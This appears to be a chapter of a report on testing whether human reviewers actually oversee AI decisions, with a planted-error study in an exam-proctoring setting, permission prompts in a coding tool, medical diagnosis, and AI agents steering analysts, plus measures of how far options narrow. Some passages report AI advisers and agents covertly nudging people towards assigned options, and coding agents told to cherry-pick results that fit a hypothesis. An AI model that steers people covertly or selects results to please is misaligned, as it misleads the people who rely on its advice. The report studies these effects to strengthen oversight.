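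### False cheating alerts in an online exam

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, ran a planted-error test at Duolingo, which offers an online English exam. An AI model analyses how long test takers hold each key and pause between keys, and raises an alert if the rhythm suggests that they are copying text. The alert has no effect by itself. A proctor, who checks exams for cheating, watches a recording afterwards and accepts or rejects the alert.

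In early 2025 the researchers picked 170 finished exams in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found anything wrong, and attached a false alert to each. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision could not hurt them. Proctors always work from recordings of finished exams, so these cases did not stand out. The proctors rejected 50 per cent of the false alerts.

The guidelines at the time listed irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as signs for proctors to look for in the video. Irregular typing was close to what the AI had already reported, so a proctor who looked for it could confirm an alert without finding independent evidence. In March 2025 Duolingo dropped irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious. In July the researchers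 repeated the test with 170 different exams, and the proctors rejected 71 per cent of the false alerts.

#### Did the new guidelines let more cheats through?

Proctors also rejected a larger share of the alerts the AI had actually raised, 13 per cent compared with 9 per cent before. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accusing fewer innocent people and missing more guilty ones, but they could not check which of these alerts were correct.

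The planted errors help to narrow down why proctors rejected more genuine alerts under the new guidelines. Suppose proctors reject a genuine alert that is false as often as they reject a planted one, and never reject a correct one. They rejected half of the planted alerts under the old guidelines, so a 9 per cent rejection rate for genuine alerts would mean that 18 per cent of them were false. Under the new guidelines, proctors would reject 71 per cent of those false alerts, or 13 per cent of all genuine alerts, which is the figure the researchers found. The whole increase could therefore be innocent people whom proctors now cleared. At the other extreme, if every genuine alert was correct, proctors let four more cheats go for every 100 genuine alerts under the new guidelines.

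Duolingo introduced the guidelines for all proctors at once, so other changes between February and July may also have affected the results. The planted alerts may also have been unusually easy to reject, because the researchers chose exams in which the AI had detected no sign of copying. Real false alarms come from typing that resembles copying, so proctors might well catch fewer of them.

#### Differences between groups of test takers

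The catch rate differed greatly between nationalities. The table gives Belzak and colleagues' estimates of the share of false alerts that proctors rejected.

| Test takers | Original guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected fewer than one in five false alerts about Chinese test takers. Each figure rests on only 15 to 30 people, so most are imprecise. But the initial gap between Chinese and Western test takers was too large to put down to chance, as was the improvement for Chinese test takers. A hospital that planted errors only in the files of its most typical patients would miss a gap like this.

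### Dangerous commands in a coding tool

A much larger test involved Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. The tool can run commands on the user's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what.

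They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). An automated check that classifies each command as safe or risky before it runs stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The table below shows the overlap between the two.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

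People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5 per cent. Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 per cent for the check alone to 89.6 per cent.

If people had done as well on those 116 commands as on the full set, they would have stopped about 16 rather than six. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people too. Because six is a small number, the true share that people would stop could be anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent, but even at 11 per cent they would miss most of the check's mistakes.

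The protection a reviewer adds therefore depends on which errors the other safeguards already stop. Suppose the invented desk has a program that blocks any plan the home-care company cannot deliver. Testers should then plant errors that this program lets through, because having a nurse catch errors the program already blocks adds no protection.

#### How far the result carries

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and people might do better or worse, relative to software, on mistakes that take knowledge of the project to recognise. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked.

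Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in its announcement that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Figures from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits, and an AI model did the grading.

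### Approval fatigue

The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. People often call the testers' decline approval fatigue, meaning that the more requests a person has to approve, the less carefully they check each one. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that repeated requests wear people down, and these figures measure that effect.

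Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If the placement was not random, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. A desk that plants errors at random times avoids this problem.

In real use, people reject about 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. So people who approve nearly every request of one kind will readily reject requests of another. Plans set the direction of the work, which users usually have opinions about, and there are far fewer plans than commands. The two rates can't be compared as measures of how well people review, because most permission requests are for routine commands that nobody has reason to refuse, and a user may reject a perfectly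 safe plan as a matter of taste.

The 3 per cent is worrying because the testers approved 86 per cent of the planted commands, which they should have refused.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and 62 per cent had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. At the invented desk, the equivalent would be a nurse who accepts all the day's plans with one click in the morning. The override rate might barely change, but the catch rate for planted errors would drop to zero on those days.

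### Physicians whose AI got worse

Reviewers also have to notice when a system stops working. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a randomised trial of this, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. In the last block, the researchers also made what the physicians heard differ from what they saw.

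The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Because the AI was never right in the last block, physicians could answer correctly there only by rejecting its answer. They did so in a little over half of the cases, a far higher catch rate than the programmers'. Yet only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. Many physicians evidently rejected wrong answers repeatedly without concluding that the system had failed.

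Correcting errors without reporting them is a separate kind of failure for an organisation. A nurse at the invented desk who replaces ten bad plans in a week helps ten patients, but colleagues will keep accepting similar plans unless the nurse reports the problem. Testers can also measure whether anyone reports a recurring problem by planting several errors of the same kind within a few days.

#### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

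Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Designers of such systems often propose this technique, known as cognitive forcing, to reduce over-reliance on AI. It did not improve performance. In the last block, these physicians were right in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

With so few participants, some of that gap may be chance, so the trial does not establish that judging first does harm. But it also does not support treating the technique as a safeguard, and a hospital that adopts it should plant errors before and after the change to see whether it works there. Neely also notes that the trial was a laboratory task on a single diagnostic skill, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems fail less abruptly.

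#### Why a satisfaction survey won't do

People can be satisfied with an AI that misleads them, so asking reviewers whether the AI gives good advice is easier than testing them but less reliable. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports on an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three worse ones. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option.

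These two advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Between 79 and 87 per cent of participants in those decisions still called them helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. The participants were choosing for themselves and had no duty to check the advice, so professional reviewers may be more critical. Still, an 80 per cent approval rating in a staff survey would not be enough to conclude that the AI was working properly.

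### Randomising the recommendation when no answer is wrong

A planted error must be a recommendation that an expert can identify as wrong, but in many decisions competent people would disagree about what to choose. At the invented desk, a 10-day plan and a 12-day plan might suit a patient equally well. If the AI preselects 10 days and the nurse leaves it, nobody has made a mistake, but the log doesn't show whether the patient would have received 12 days if the AI had preselected 12.

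Albright had to find a change in the law that separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of new information. A tester can separate them by choosing the recommendation with a coin flip. The coin carries no information about the case, so if outcomes differ between heads and tails by more than chance would explain, the recommendation caused the difference.

#### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

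Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the aim was to find out whether experts make the important decisions or defer to their AI agents.

Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and the analyst had to recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The task involved five decisions, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each.

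| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the result | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Each farm equally |
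| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

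On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about 50 per cent of the time. The effect of the agent's preference is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other. If they followed the agent 86 per cent of the time whichever option it favoured, those shares are 86 and 14 per cent, and the effect is 72 percentage points.

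If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the 72-point figure means that the coin determined the choice in about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin fell, and the coin matched that choice by luck about half the time. Adding those 14 matches to the 72 gives the 86 per cent.

#### Whether the analysts had views of their own

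KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of the decisions, and that in 39 per cent the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement increased switching by 53 percentage points. If physicians behave similarly, this might help explain why judging first did not protect them.

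The analysts rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may not have been hiding anything. Someone who asks for a justification usually wants reasons, and an analyst convinced by a good argument may sincerely regard it as their own. But this limits what an organisation can learn from written explanations. If nurses at the invented desk write a sentence about why they accepted a plan, a reason that sounds independent may have come from the AI's summary of the case.

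#### The final recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation, whether to end or extend the service, was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial produced 200 analytical decisions but only 50 final recommendations, so its estimate of the effect on recommendations was much less precise. The true effect may be zero or considerably larger than 17 points.

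The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the first four decisions affect how large the service's benefit appears to be. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says the fictional board would need a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. An analyst whose estimate falls below that has good reason to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent favours at that point.

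Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, the earlier coin flips have largely determined the final recommendation before a manager who carefully reviews only that recommendation sees it.

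#### What the trial measures

The trial measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's preference, whatever the analysts' reasons. The 86 per cent is not an error rate, because both options were defensible each time. It also does not prove that analysts were lazy, since the agent gave honest arguments that some may have found convincing. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open how many were persuaded and how many just went along.

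It also does not show that the analysts would have been better off without the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The analysts may not have been randomly assigned to use AI, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. But an agent could easily prevent many technical mistakes and still decide most questions of judgement.

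Ordinary agents have preferences even without instructions to take sides, which answers the objection that the trial created the influence it measured. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Outside the trial, the agent would therefore favour the same options for nearly everyone who used it. Ten teams that used the same agent might reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation, even though the same preferences had influenced all ten.

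The trial had only one task, with artificial data, in a field new to the analysts. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and the AI's bias does not clash with their own. A nurse may care much more about whether a patient gets enough help at home than most people would about how to weight fictional farms.

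### A coin flip at the discharge desk

A randomised trial at the invented desk would show how strongly the default influences the nurse's choice. Experienced clinicians would identify patients for whom two of the three plans on the screen are equally suitable, and the software would then preselect one of the two at random. Because both plans are good, whichever one the nurse leaves selected or chooses instead can take effect. The trial therefore needs no hidden ordering system like the one for planted errors, but it depends on the clinicians being right that the two plans are equally good.

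Suppose the desk runs this with 200 patients who could have either 10 or 12 days of care. The 12-day plan goes to 80 of the 100 patients for whom it is preselected, and to 25 of the 100 for whom the 10-day plan is preselected. Changing the preselected plan has therefore shifted the share of patients who receive the 12-day plan by 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 43 to 67.

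A large shift can be harmless, because a nurse with no reason to prefer either plan saves time by leaving the default in place and can spend that time on a patient whose plan looks wrong. Planted errors show whether nurses do this. If they stop 80 per cent of the errors, they are relying on the AI mainly where doing so does little harm, whereas if they stop only 15 per cent, they are relying on it almost everywhere.

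Even in the first case, the effect adds up when the AI always favours the same option. Suppose either plan would be suitable for 2,000 of the desk's 10,000 patients a year. Preselecting 10 days instead of 12 for all of them would change the plan for about 1,100 patients and remove about 2,200 days of home care a year, even if no nurse made a mistake.

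## Measuring how far the options have narrowed

Randomising the preselected plan shows how much nurses depend on the default when choosing among the plans on the screen, but not how often a patient needed one of the seven plans the AI left out. Finding that out requires measuring the *option set*, the actions a reviewer can choose from in a case. *Narrowing* means removing actions from that set or making them harder to see or reach.

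### Three option sets

"The options" can refer to three different sets. The *permitted set* is everything the rules allow. The *displayed set* is what the screen shows. The *ready set* is what the reviewer can choose without extra permission or delay.

At the hypothetical discharge desk, ten plans are permitted but only three are displayed. After 4 p.m., only those three are ready to use, because the other seven need a senior nurse's agreement, which nobody can give then.

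The displayed and ready sets can differ. If the screen offered a place in a rehabilitation clinic that a nurse had to confirm by phone, that plan would be displayed but not ready. A hidden plan would be ready if a nurse could type in its code from memory. An auditor should therefore list all three sets for the same case at the same time of day. A policy document contains only the permitted set, and a screenshot only the displayed set.

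### Options that disappear before anyone looks

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who chooses teaching. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and has already ruled it out for her, along with most other occupations. Anyone who saw only her final decision would think she had chosen freely.

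Software can narrow options just as early, as when the Polish profiles determined which programmes a person could apply for. In hiring, a filter may remove applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder figure that 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review.

#### A shortlist that recruiters could bypass

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied a milder filter at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose database holds more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 an AI has shown recruiters 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can check this list or skip it, and either way they can search the whole database themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

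For each stage, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women with available CVs reached it by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's list of 100 | 0.64 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after a further search by recruiters who had checked the list | 0.88 |

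Recruiters partly corrected the AI's skew when they picked from its list, and the candidates they found by searching further were even more balanced. A workflow that confined them to the list would have prevented that search.

Recruiters chose when to check the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratios also compare all available CVs rather than equally qualified candidates, so they partly reflect the different occupations men and women work in. Kaya works for Jobindex.

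People narrow the options too. Recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, a tiny part of the database. When they skipped the AI's list, the ratio among the CVs they looked at was 0.69, hardly better than the AI's 0.64. An audit should therefore compare the AI's narrowing with the narrowing people would do without it.

#### Applicants who stay on the screen

People may not consider every option even when all of them remain visible. Wilson and colleagues gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five job applicants for an interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the white applicants 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended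 only the Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants.

Most participants had little hiring experience, and no real job was at stake. But the applicants the AI passed over were on the screen and as easy to select as the rest. The displayed and ready sets had not narrowed, so an audit of those sets alone would have missed the effect.

#### Checking what a filter removed

To measure narrowing that happens before cases reach the human reviewer, an auditor has to examine the cases the filter discarded. Suppose another program passes only 10,000 of the invented hospital's 40,000 departing patients a year to the discharge desk. The desk's log has no record of the other 30,000, so experts read a random 300 of their files and find six patients who needed aftercare. That is only 2 per cent, but it amounts to about 600 patients a year (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 280 to 1,290).

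### Counting options

The simplest measure of an option set is its size. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible rules must compare the freedom that sets offer by counting their options. In plain terms, the rules are:

1. Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
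2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If someone adds the same new option to two sets, or removes the same option from both, their ranking does not change.

At the invented desk, these rules oddly give a nurse choosing between 8 and 10 days of home care as much freedom as one choosing between home care and a rehabilitation clinic. By the first rule, a nurse who can offer only 10 days of home care has as much freedom as one who can offer only the clinic. By the third rule, adding 8 days of home care to both menus keeps their freedom equal. The same steps show that any two menus of equal size offer equal freedom, and the second rule ranks larger menus higher.

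The standard objection is that near-duplicates and bad options count as much as any other option. A supplier could double the number of plans on the screen by adding 9, 11 and 13 days of home care, or three plans that suit nobody. Foster traces the problem to the first rule, which ignores what the options are. Even if the other two rules are weakened, they permit only counting, counting up to some maximum, or treating all sets as equal.

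Philosophers also disagree about whether having options is valuable in itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that it is not, using a counterexample to show that the conditions such a value would have to meet cannot all hold. A hospital can judge its software without settling this, because the nurse is choosing for someone else. A plan the software hides therefore matters mainly if some patient would be better off with it or would want it.

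### The effective number of options in use

A count also ignores how often people use each option. Ecologists have the same difficulty with a forest that contains fifty species of tree but consists almost entirely of beech. Their solution is the *effective number*, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains as the number of types there would be in an equally diverse collection where all types were equally common. One version uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about which type will come next:

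effective number = exp(−Σ *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of patients who receive a particular plan, and the sum runs over all plans in use. If one plan goes to 70 per cent of patients and three others go to 10 per cent each, the first contributes 0.25 to the sum and the others 0.23 each. The total is 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6.

| Use of the plans at the invented desk | Plans in use | Effective number |
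|---|---|---|
| Ten plans at 10% each | 10 | 10 |
| Four plans at 25% each | 4 | 4 |
| One plan at 70%, three at 10% each | 4 | 2.6 |
| One plan at 91%, nine at 1% each | 10 | 1.6 |

*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes a family of formulas that includes this one. A plain count gives the most weight to rare options. Another member of the family, 1 / Σ *p*², gives more weight to common ones and puts the third row at 1.9 instead of 2.6. Comparisons between two years or two hospitals should use the same formula for both.

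#### Near-duplicates

The entropy formula still treats every plan as completely different from the others. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) states that a good diversity measure should not change when two identical types are merged, and the entropy formula fails this test. If a hospital gave its only plan two names and used each equally often, the effective number would be 2 rather than 1.

*How to partition diversity* (2014) describes a version that corrects for this. Experts first rate how similar each pair of plans is, from 0 to 1. The formula then replaces each plan's share inside the logarithm with the sum of all plans' shares, each weighted by its similarity to that plan. Suppose nurses use plans of 8, 10 and 12 days equally often. If experts rate the similarity of neighbouring plans at 0.9 and that of the 8- and 12-day plans at 0.8, the effective number falls from 3 to about 1.1.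 The result depends on the experts' ratings, so the audit should report them too.

#### Varied use without any choice

Even a corrected effective number measures what patients received, not what nurses were able to choose. It would be 10 if the AI preselected each of the ten plans for a tenth of the patients and the nurses accepted every preselection. If nearly all patients needed the same plan, it would be close to 1 even when the nurses had all ten plans on the screen and plenty of time to choose.

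### How often the best plan is missing

Foster discusses another way to compare option sets, for someone who does not yet know what they will want. One set is at least as good as another if, whatever the person turns out to prefer, its best option is at least as good as the other's. A nurse is uncertain about which patient comes next, so what matters is whether the menu contains a good plan for each patient. A menu of 8, 10 and 12 days of home care has a good plan for patients who need about ten days, but not for those who need twenty.

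The *exclusion rate* is the share of cases in which the options shown leave out the action an independent expert would choose. At the invented desk, clinicians who do not work there read 1,000 past files and choose one of the ten plans for each patient, without knowing which three the AI showed. In 180 cases their plan was not among the three, so the exclusion rate is 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 20. At that rate, the clinicians' choice would be missing for about 1,800 patients a year, or five a day.

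A nurse who chose only from the plans on the screen could not have picked the clinicians' plan for any of those patients. A planted-error test can miss this problem if the right plan is always one of the other two shown. The nurses might then catch most planted errors but be unable to correct many real ones.

#### What to compare it with

Three plans drawn at random from ten would leave out the clinicians' choice 70 per cent of the time, so the AI's exclusion rate of 18 per cent is far better than chance. A tougher comparison is a fixed list of the three plans that clinicians choose most often. If those plans covered 75 per cent of cases, the list would leave out the clinicians' choice 25 per cent of the time, and the AI would be only 7 percentage points better.

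Clinicians also disagree with one another. The hospital could ask a second clinician to name three plans for each patient. If the first clinician's choice was missing from those three in 10 per cent of cases, more than half of the AI's 18 per cent might reflect ordinary professional disagreement.

#### What the exclusion rate misses

The exclusion rate doesn't distinguish cases where a displayed plan was nearly as good as the clinicians' own choice from cases where every displayed plan was clearly worse. The clinicians might put 110 of the 180 cases in the first group, which would leave 70 patients, or 7 per cent of the sample, in the second. The hospital should report this second figure alongside the exclusion rate.

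An average can also hide a group for whom the menu usually fails. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients live alone, and they account for 90 of the 180 exclusions. Their exclusion rate is 60 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the other patients.

Finally, the clinicians should be able to write down a plan that is not among the ten. Otherwise the test cannot detect that the permitted set is too small.

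### The cost of reaching a hidden option

A nurse can still use a plan that isn't on the screen if it is easy enough to reach. The difficulty of reaching it is the extra effort and delay compared with choosing a displayed plan. The figures below are invented, but they follow the rules in the desk's map.

| | Plan on the screen | Hidden plan, before 4 p.m. | Hidden plan, after 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
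| Clicks | 1 | 9 | 9, plus a message |
| Signatures | None | 1 | 1 |
| Added time | None | 25 minutes | Until at least 7 a.m. |

With five exclusions a day, requesting the right plan every time would add about two hours of work and waiting, even if every request came before 4 p.m. The nurses may let some of the displayed plans stand for that reason alone.

A hospital can get real figures by asking nurses, at different times of day, to find and order a specific hidden plan for a test patient. It should record how many nurses give up or miss the deadline as well as the average time, because the average covers only successful attempts.

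Timing nurses on a named plan tells them that the plan exists, but in real work a nurse who has never heard of a plan will not look for it. The hospital could first ask each nurse to list the available plans from memory. If new nurses can name only four of the ten, making the other six quicker to order will not help them much.

#### Does the order of the list matter?

An option can also become harder to reach when it moves down a list. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 348 people, who each browsed 150 films, books or podcasts and picked between 10 and 15. Some saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw it in an order an AI had chosen, either for people in general or for them personally. The order barely affected how varied or popular their choices were.

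That result suggests that reordering a full list has a milder effect than shortening it. But these participants were choosing entertainment for themselves, with every option available and no plan already selected. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who had four minutes and saw explicit recommendations, followed the AI closely. A nurse at a quarter to five is in a situation more like theirs, so a hospital should test how the order of options on its own screens affects choices.

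### When concentrated choices do no harm

Suppose the effective number of plans at the invented desk falls from 6 to 2.6 in the year after it starts using the AI. The nurses may have stopped considering useful plans. Or the earlier variety may have come from each nurse habitually favouring a familiar plan, and the AI may now be matching plans to patients more consistently. Having fewer options can also help people choose well, as Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues found in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025).

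The clinicians' independent choices can settle part of this. If their effective number for the same patients is also about 2.6, and their plans mostly match the ones the patients received, the concentration probably reflects what patients need. If their effective number is 6, the desk is probably neglecting some useful plans. The match matters too, because two sets of choices can be equally concentrated but give the same plans to different patients.

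#### Gains and losses behind an average

Independent choices can also reveal patients who are worse off with a system that helps on average. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that restrict people to a short list of possible answers. It counts a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

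Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision with both the full list of options and the system's shorter one. Researchers can still use decisions people make unaided to estimate the system's harm if they assume that anyone who would pick the right answer from the full list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when its list omits the right answer and the person would have found it unaided. The assumption is natural, but nobody can verify it.

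Suppose nurses at the invented desk match the clinicians in 600 of the 1,000 cases when they choose from all ten plans without the AI, and in 690 when they choose from the AI's three plans.

| | Nurses alone | Nurses with three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' plan is on the AI's screen (820 cases) | 510 matches | 690 matches |
| Clinicians' plan is missing (180 cases) | 90 matches | 0 matches |
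| All 1,000 cases | 600 matches | 690 matches |

The AI improves the total by 90, but under the assumption, 180 patients gain and 90 lose. A report of average accuracy would omit those 90 losses. The 2024 paper found a similar trade-off in data from two studies of human predictions, where the most accurate settings were not the least harmful. The hospital might be able to keep most of the gain and reduce the loss by making hidden plans easier to reach.

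The clinicians in this comparison may be wrong. If the AI leaves out a plan that they like but that does patients little good, the omission still raises the AI's exclusion rate. Only evidence about patients' health could show who was right, and that evidence has the gaps described earlier. The clinicians should also come from a hospital that doesn't use the AI, because people who have used its menus for years may have stopped thinking of the plans it rarely shows.

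### Reviewers who share one model

A group of reviewers can lose variety even if each of them chooses as widely as before. Suppose five nurses see similar patients and choose from the same five plans. Before the AI is introduced, each nurse gives 60 per cent of patients a favourite plan and 10 per cent each of the other four, and every nurse has a different favourite. The effective number of plans is 3.4 for each nurse and 5 for the group. Afterwards, all five nurses have the same favourite. Each nurse's number is still 3.4, but the group's has fallen from 5 to 3.4.

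*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes that the entropy version can separate variety within groups from variety between them. Here, the desk's figure divided by the individual figure would be 1 if the nurses all used the same mix of plans, and 5 if no two of them ever used the same plan. It fell from 1.5 before the AI to 1.0 after it.

An AI can affect variety between people differently from variety within each person's choices. Matz and colleagues also had an AI choose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. A generic version pushed people towards popular pages more strongly than a personalised version that used information about each user, but the personalised version narrowed the range of topics each person followed more. An AI that adapted to each nurse's habits might preserve the differences between nurses while narrowing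 each nurse's own range.

#### Why sameness matters

Similar choices can make care more consistent, but reviewers who choose alike may also make the same mistakes. If two nurses each independently catch 30 per cent of wrong plans, together they catch 51 per cent. If both rely on the same AI summary and miss the same errors, the second nurse catches no additional ones.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers overlap more than human ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. The three AI reviewers used models from three companies, so buying from several suppliers may not restore the variety. However, each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper,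 which may have steered them all towards the most obvious problems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which draws on papers and reviews from a large machine-learning conference, also found that AI reviewers are less diverse than human ones.

But about a quarter of the AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel can therefore widen the range of issues the panel considers, though a panel of only AI reviewers would probably narrow that range.

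#### Twenty runs of the same coding agent

AI agents do not always converge on one method. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human research teams had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent completed the task 20 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts.

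The researchers then compared the statistical models built by the agents and by a sample of 20 human teams. They recorded which of 174 possible decisions, such as which countries to include, went into each model. To measure how similar two models were, they divided the number of decisions the models shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median similarity was 0.70 among Codex's models, and about 0.45 both among Claude Code's models and among the human teams' models. Claude Code tried about 53 models per run, compared with 16 per human team.

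Both agents nevertheless narrowed the choice of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. An overall similarity score would not show this difference, even though the choice of countries can affect a study's result.

These findings seem to conflict with the trial of 50 analysts, where an agent with no assigned preference nearly always chose the same options. Both results could hold, because that trial covered only five major decisions, and an agent may vary many details while favouring the same answers to the main questions. Alizadeh and colleagues also had the agents work alone, so their study does not show how much 20 people using one agent would differ.

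A shared instruction can align conclusions even if the methods vary. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex the number rose only from 3 to 5. A hospital or its supplier could shift every nurse's judgement at once by adding a sentence to the instructions of the AI the nurses share.

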